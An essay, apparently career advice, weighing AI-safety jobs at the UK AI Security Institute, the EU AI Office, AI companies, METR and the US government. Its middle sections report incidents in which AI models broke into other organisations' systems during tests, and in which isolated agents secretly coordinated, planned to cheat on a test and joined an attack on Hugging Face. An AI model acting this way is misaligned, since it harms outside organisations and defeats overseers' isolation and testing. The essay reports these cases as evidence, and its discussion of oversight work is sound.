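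These examples can't show what usually happens. Companies and universities announce impressive recruits, and people with good jobs keep their web pages up to date, but somebody who wrote AI briefings for two years and then moved to pensions policy leaves almost no public trace. Even the AISI careers described here are a tiny, unrepresentative share of its staff, who numbered about 250 in August 2025.

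There seems to be no public count of where people go after AISI or the AI Office. The nearest official figure covers the whole department that used to contain AISI. In a parliamentary answer, published by Parallel Parliament as *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, the department said that about 30 people left in 2023–24 and about 100 joined. It did not say where the leavers went, and it did not yet have figures on how long people stayed.

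Another reason not to credit government with all of this success is that Leung, Irving and Korbak had worked at leading AI companies before AISI hired them, and Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, a well-known AI institute in Montreal. Korbak might have reached OpenAI just as easily by moving straight from Anthropic. Finding out what AISI adds would require comparing him with similar researchers who never worked there.

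### Does the experience transfer?

In its old review of the civil service, 80,000 Hours warned that government experience is "less flexible" than experience in some private-sector jobs, such as management consulting. It reported a common view that people move more easily from business into the civil service than the other way, because private employers doubt that officials understand profit or are willing to take risks. It still considered the civil service good preparation for think tanks and nonprofits.

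That warning probably still holds for a policy generalist who wants to join an ordinary company. It applies poorly to AISI's technical staff, because AI companies need people who can break safeguards and don't much mind where they learned how. Clifford's move shows that AI companies also want people who understand governments, but he had advised the Prime Minister directly, and a mid-ranking official who drafted consultation papers can't expect the same interest.

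EU citizens can move between AISI and the AI Office more easily than other people can, because AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical work, whereas the AI Office recruits only EU citizens. A French researcher could move between London and Brussels in either direction, but a British researcher without an EU passport could not leave AISI for a job at the AI Office.

Rajkumar also took his UK government experience to the EU. He left the UK government in August 2024 after two years, during which he helped found AISI and was a leading figure behind the Bletchley Park summit, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Nitarshan Rajkumar* lists him among the vice-chairs who then led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice.

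There is little evidence that a few years in Brussels will prepare people for more influential work in the United States, as some hope. Mazzini did go to an American university, but he had also brought experience from the United States to Brussels. He started working for the EU in 2001, left in 2009 to study in the United States, and became interested in technology policy while working there, as he told IESE Insight. He returned to Europe in 2017 and led the drafting of the AI Act. His career suggests that time in the United States can help someone in Brussels at least as much as the reverse.

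The American government rarely hires foreigners, so working for an American company is a more realistic route to US policy. Anthropic's partnerships post could be based in San Francisco, Washington or London. The company treated experience at AISI as equivalent to experience at the American testing centre, wanted applicants to be familiar with the EU Code of Practice, and was willing to sponsor visas. This is only one vacancy, but it is some evidence that European experience can be useful abroad.

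### What makes it harder to leave

Technical skills age quickly in this field. AISI's hardest cyber test of April 2026 was too easy for the best models by the end of the year, so an evaluator who spent 2026 in meetings would have missed most of the work that kept her skills useful. The risk is greatest for specialists who gradually become managers or advisers, and for technology specialists in Brussels who end up spending their days on case files. The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page lists five days a year for learning, a training allowance and plenty of computing power. These benefits help, but regular hands-on testing probably does more to keep skills current.

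Even active AISI researchers may not gain some skills. Irving notes that research requiring very large training runs or full access to the inner workings of the most advanced models goes most smoothly inside a company. Researchers are unlikely to learn how to train such models in government.

In Brussels, a person's first unit tends to shape her later jobs, but she has limited control over where she is placed. The European Commission will assign its 2027 recruits according to their strengths and the AI Office's changing needs, and it does not guarantee a job title or description. A technologist who hoped to test models could end up mostly checking whether companies had filed the right documents. The initial contract lasts one year, so she could leave after that without breaking it.

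Promotion is also less certain than early recruits may have expected. In June 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu advertised "ample opportunities" for leadership roles in the growing office. The post of head of the Safety Unit then stayed vacant for well over a year. MLex reported that it went to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. A 28-year-old machine-learning specialist could not have had that much experience, although one appointment doesn't prove that technical staff can't be promoted.

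The comfort of a permanent post creates a different problem. An official with a secure job and a good salary may stay in a unit where she has no influence, especially if the alternative is a nonprofit with funding for two years. If she gives up the post, it is also hard to get another, because so few applicants succeed. Contract agents don't have this temptation, and some may do better work because they know they will have to leave.

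### When officials leave for AI companies

Clifford's appointment at Anthropic started an argument about whose interests such moves serve. He had written the government's AI action plan and stepped down as the Prime Minister's adviser in 2025. In 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which spends public money on research, much of it related to AI.

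Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked ministers how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Three days after her letter, Clifford resigned from ARIA, saying he didn't want his new job to distract from its work (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026).

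openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's sovereign AI* raises a wider objection, which giving up the chair didn't answer. It argues that British start-ups will now compete for government contracts with a lobbyist who can telephone every important politician and official, and who got that access because he was supposed to champion those start-ups. Former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak has also gone to work with Anthropic.

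City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* raises the concern that the prospect of a technology job could distort officials' decisions while they are still in office. An official who hopes to join Anthropic might hesitate to recommend a rule that Anthropic dislikes. A tester could have the opposite incentive, because a company that wants to strengthen its safeguards has good reason to hire the person who broke them.

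Clifford's own explanation was that no single actor should make the decisions that shape AI's impact, and that Anthropic took this seriously. A former official in such a job could persuade a company to share more with governments. But the company pays him to represent its interests, so outsiders should look at what it actually agrees to share.

A move is more likely to improve safety when the new job is safety work. After the attack on Hugging Face, it is clearly good for the world for OpenAI to employ people who know how to monitor agents. Korbak can also work on OpenAI's systems directly, while at AISI he could only have recommended changes to them.

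A seat on a company's board could give a former official still more influence. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee that supervises safety across the company, citing his experience at the American government's testing centre. Financial News (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies recruit former officials to influence regulation. Such appointments could serve both safety and that aim, since the same knowledge helps a director ask awkward safety questions and helps a company anticipate what a regulator will do.

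Government still loses something when a good tester leaves. Colleagues have to take over her work, and the company she joins learns how AISI attacks its safeguards, which could help it prepare for the next test without making the model safer in other ways. The size of the loss depends largely on how quickly and how well AISI replaces her. AISI loses little if it hires someone equally good within a month, and the company gains an experienced safety researcher. But if the post stays empty for a year, the government could have nobody able to check the safeguards she now builds.

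## How do they compare with AI companies, nonprofits and the US government?

A tester who leaves AISI for an AI company can fix safeguards herself, but she no longer reports to ministers or sees rival companies' unreleased models. Nonprofits and the US government offer other combinations of access and influence. The table compares these employers on five points. Its last column is partly guesswork, because employers rarely say how good their second-choice candidate was.

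| Employer | Access to models | Power to change decisions | Independence from companies | Freedom to speak | Who else could do the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unreleased models, if companies and Washington agree | Can warn companies and ministers | Companies can end its access | Can publish research, but not criticise ministers | Many juniors, few directors |
| AI Office | Can demand it by law | Can order changes and fine | Doesn't need companies' consent | Very little | Few who know both law and AI |
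| AI company | Full, even during training | Direct, if managers agree | None | Employer controls the evidence | Many, because pay is high |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Whatever a company grants | Persuasion and publicity | Companies can end its access | Wide, except for company secrets | Few with enough expertise |
| US government | Early access to some new models | Law over developers and chips | Varies with the party in power | Very little | Americans only, for most posts |

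### AI companies

Geoffrey Irving led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he started at AISI in April 2024. He gave two main reasons for the move in *Why I joined AISI*. He thought safety research was advancing too slowly relative to AI, so he wanted to help governments understand the risks and help companies coordinate on safer choices. He also expected to have much more impact at AISI than on a company's safety team, because all of AI safety was short of people but the shortage was worse in technical work close to policy, especially among senior researchers. All but one of the many people he asked for advice thought AISI was the better choice.

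That argument depends on how many people have already followed it. Irving himself wrote that it would be bad if every safety researcher worked close to policy. AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, so the shortage has probably eased for junior posts. It seems to have continued for senior ones, since Irving was still appealing for research directors when he left.

He also worries that safety work at companies can speed up AI development. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, and the revenue can pay for a stronger model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety team cuts the risk from each new generation of models by 10 per cent, but its work also lets the company release a generation every 11 months instead of every 12. Over 11 years, the company releases 12 generations instead of 11, so the total risk falls by less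 than 2 per cent rather than by 10.

The result would be better if rivals were about to release equally strong models anyway, since the team would then improve safety without speeding things up much. Irving thought the benefits of company safety work outweighed the harm in many cases, but he found the trade-off uncomfortable and was relieved to do work he felt sure was good overall. AISI doesn't avoid the problem completely, though, because a company that fixes a weakness with AISI's help may be able to release its model sooner.

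One argument for joining a company is how much its staff can see. After Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic's staff searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), including some from training. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The outsiders who investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face worked with about 1,300 transcripts.

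Company staff can also act on what they find. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made within a month of disclosing its first three incidents. The company blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An AISI researcher could have diagnosed the same faults in the models, but only Anthropic's staff could try to train them out of Claude. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, to improve safety. There is no public record of AISI or the AI Office causing a similar slowdown.

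These are strong points, although both companies acted after embarrassing incidents, when customers and governments were also pressing them to change. Full access also didn't guarantee a full search. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of others. Its staff found the missed transcripts, and with them a fourth break-in from January, only because they were collecting material for the nonprofit METR in August.

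When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside, because most of the research he wanted to do seemed to need a company's models and computing power. In his second essay, *Reflections on AISI*, he calls this "a bad take". Some research does go most smoothly inside a company, but he thinks people there come to see that research as the important part, and that shared culture and groupthink then keep their safety teams to a fairly narrow set of strategies. If he is right, one more researcher at a company will probably work on an idea that several colleagues are already pursuing, while one outside might test an idea nobody has tried.

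This weakens the case for companies more than it strengthens the case for government. Irving says AISI's work is sometimes good because AISI is part of the British government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A nonprofit could do the second kind of work just as well. Irving left because he was moving to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, so his departure doesn't show that he prefers nonprofits to AISI. But OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there, and he founded an alignment nonprofit instead of joining either. That is only one person's choice, but few people have known all the options so well.

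AI company employees have some freedom to speak publicly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. British and EU officials could not easily have signed a similar letter to their own governments. But company employees can't publish the internal evidence behind their fears without their employer's agreement.

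### Nonprofits

METR has no legal power in any country, yet in 2026 it had more access inside AI companies than most regulators have had. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Meta took part even though it had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but joining a short study commits a company to much less than signing a code.

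Three later investigations show what METR could get and on what terms. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

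| Subject | METR's access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine researchers | OpenAI set the scope and could redact anything non-public |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| AI research at Anthropic | 11 weeks, about 15 interviews, internal data | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but not the main conclusions |

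The OpenAI investigation produced findings any government would have wanted. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and planned how to cheat on their test. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit for the investigators, but invited them back twice. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI gave them about four times as many transcripts.

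METR acknowledged several limits to its investigation. OpenAI left a later break-in to its own systems out of the investigation, along with its plans for preventing another attack. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It had only three investigators for over a thousand very long transcripts, so it had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught them. More investigators could have checked more of the transcripts by hand, which suggests that a skilled recruit could make a real difference at METR.

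METR criticised Anthropic in reviews that Anthropic allowed it to publish. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

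METR's team was examining Anthropic from August to October. In September, after a request from the White House, Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1. As part of a foreign government, AISI had a disadvantage that METR, an American nonprofit, did not. But Anthropic did not give METR unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company equipment and desks, while Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR didn't need a law to get this access, but governments may have helped, since Anthropic had recently signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or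 evaluators.

It is harder to show that METR has changed a company's decisions. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of a review of Anthropic's February risk report, the second covering revisions METR expected Anthropic to make. METR influenced the report, but there is no public record of it delaying a model's release, so its record here is no better than AISI's.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too weak to matter because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company couldn't withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that comparable ties would generally count as a conflict of interest for an accountant. METR also admits that, when it drafted the OpenAI report, the risk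 of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its judgement calls.

Gyges is right about authority, but the same objection applies to AISI. The worry about friendship is harder for outsiders to assess. Jurkovic and colleagues published their criticism a month after Gyges wrote, which is some evidence that social ties hadn't silenced METR.

METR's staff are clearly freer to speak than AISI's. Ajeya Cotra was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, and in the week of the report she published a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. She didn't need a minister's invitation, unlike AISI's directors, who needed one before publishing their letter.

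Cotra values public evidence so highly partly because companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details with competitors in private, so they learn about each other's safety methods mostly from what they publish. She also thinks it lets outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed than company staff do, help set standards, and lets readers judge the evaluators. This is a reason to prefer jobs that produce detailed, publishable findings, which may be at METR or on an AISI research team, over jobs at the AI Office, where staff may see excellent evidence that they can never discuss. But even a nonprofit can't publish everything. Anthropic said that it redacted METR's November report to avoid helping other developers move faster, so complete openness could carry some of the risk that troubled Irving about company work.

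### Is it better to work inside government than to campaign outside it?

*More EAs should consider working for the EU*, by current and former Commission staff, claims that an extra person often seems to achieve more in the civil service than in outside advocacy. This is plausible for technical details, which officials often settle when few campaigners are paying attention. For example, campaigners can ask for outside testing of AI models, but someone else will define what counts as a test.

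The post's account of animal welfare makes a weaker case for working inside government. The Commission promised to propose a ban on cages for farm animals after 1.4 million people signed a petition, but in 2023 it dropped its planned reforms after large protests by farmers. Outsiders prompted both decisions, and the officials who had worked on the reforms couldn't save them. The staff reply that senior officials probably still had a lot of say in how to respond to the protests.

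So advocacy probably has more influence on whether a government acts at all, while work inside government has more influence on how it acts. Britain's choice not to pass a frontier AI law is a question of whether to act, and an official who disagrees with it can't say so in public. Defining "critical supplier" in the cyber bill is a question of how to act. The division isn't strict, since the outside experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice settled many details without taking a government job. The Commission staff's comparison also doesn't apply to METR, which gathers evidence instead of lobbying.

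### The American government

80,000 Hours argues for working in the US government because it has legal power over the main AI developers. The dispute over Mythos 5.1 supports the general point about the government's power. 80,000 Hours also thinks that fairly junior staff can make a big difference, because decision-makers often defer to agency employees and congressional aides. It believes that putting a good idea into practice is often harder than having one.

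An individual's chance to use that power depends heavily on elections. Jobs in Congress almost always involve working for one party. Political appointees, who set government departments' strategy, nearly always need ties to the president's party and leave when a new president takes office. A past donation to the wrong party can rule out an applicant. 80,000 Hours also warns of long hours, low job security and high turnover. British civil servants and EU officials usually keep their jobs when governments change, so someone who wants to follow frontier AI through several elections may be better off in Europe.

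80,000 Hours also thinks US government work carries more risk of doing harm than most careers in AI governance. An official who associates AI safety with one party could make it easier for the other to dismiss. Mistakes are harder to reverse in government than in a company or think tank, because government moves slowly. The official would also have little freedom to correct the record in public. For example, a congressional aide can't openly contradict the member she works for.

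Citizenship rules keep most Europeans out of these US government jobs. *AI Governance Career Paths for Europeans* estimated that a European would need about six to ten years to become a citizen, after finding an employer willing to sponsor a work visa or green card. Many relevant posts also require a security clearance, which can add months. It expected clearance to be easier for British people than for most, because Britain shares intelligence with the United States.

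This route is too slow for a European who expects transformative AI within a few years. They could influence American policy sooner at a think tank, since many hire foreigners. A few congressional jobs are also open to green card holders, though a European would need to get a green card first. Europeans who already hold an American passport have a much stronger reason to consider Washington. They could also consider state governments, which 80,000 Hours says move faster and attract less competition, although a federal law could override state policy.

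### Four candidates

If AISI offers a senior alignment researcher a post directing research, she should probably accept. Few people could do the job, and her results could influence ministers as well as companies. Her strongest alternative is to lead a nonprofit, as Irving plans to do. She could choose her own subject there and criticise anyone, but she would have to raise money and negotiate access to unreleased models. If her best idea required changing how a frontier model is trained, she would need to work at a company instead. Before joining, she should find out whether she could get a training run changed or only advise.

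An early-career machine-learning engineer has less reason to think AISI needs her in particular, because plenty of good people apply for junior posts. At least at first, she would benefit more from working there than AISI would from hiring her. Irving thinks few places are better for someone at that stage who wants to serve the public, do advanced safety research and learn from excellent research leaders. He was recruiting when he wrote this, but he had also worked at two of the main alternatives.

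Her best alternative is a company safety team, but whether she should choose it over AISI depends on the work she would do there. If she would build the systems that monitor a company's own agents, the company job is probably better, because the attack on Hugging Face showed how badly companies need such systems and her improvements could take effect within weeks. If the post has "safety" in its title but mainly involves making a product more useful, Irving's worry about speeding up AI fully applies, and she should choose AISI. An engineer with the right to work in the United States should also apply to METR, which clearly needs more people to read transcripts.

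The AI Office is one of the best options for a lawyer with EU citizenship, because no other employer open to her would let her use legal skills to make a frontier developer hand over documents. Commission staff also say that managers regard law, economics and technical fields as hard skills, so trainees with those backgrounds find it easier to stay on than those with politics degrees.

Her strongest alternative is the compliance team of an AI company. There she could read the internal documents before the Commission asked for them, and argue for a fuller answer than her colleagues wanted to give. But her job would be to protect the company, and if she lost the argument she would have to defend the weaker answer. She might choose differently if the courts decide that the AI Act doesn't cover tests that a company runs before it puts a model on the market. A lawyer who writes a company's internal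 rules for testing could then have more influence than one at the Commission.

The choice is closest for a British policy generalist. The Commission staff believe that the British civil service already has a community of officials who share effective altruist aims, and they mention that Impactful Government Careers helps more people join. She is therefore more likely to take a job that would otherwise go to someone with similar aims in the Cabinet Office than in most of the Commission. Since Brexit, however, the Commission has been closed to her unless she has an EU passport as well. She also competes with other good generalists in Whitehall.

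A policy nonprofit in London is her strongest alternative. She could keep working on frontier AI as long as the funding lasted, publish under her own name, and brief MPs from every party. But she would see fewer confidential papers than an official, and ministers could ignore her more easily. The government job is better if it comes with real responsibility, such as drafting the rules under the cyber bill that will determine which AI companies the government can inspect, but the nonprofit is better if the government team mostly works on growth and data centres. She can ask at the interview which rules the team expects to write in the next year, and who will write the first draft.
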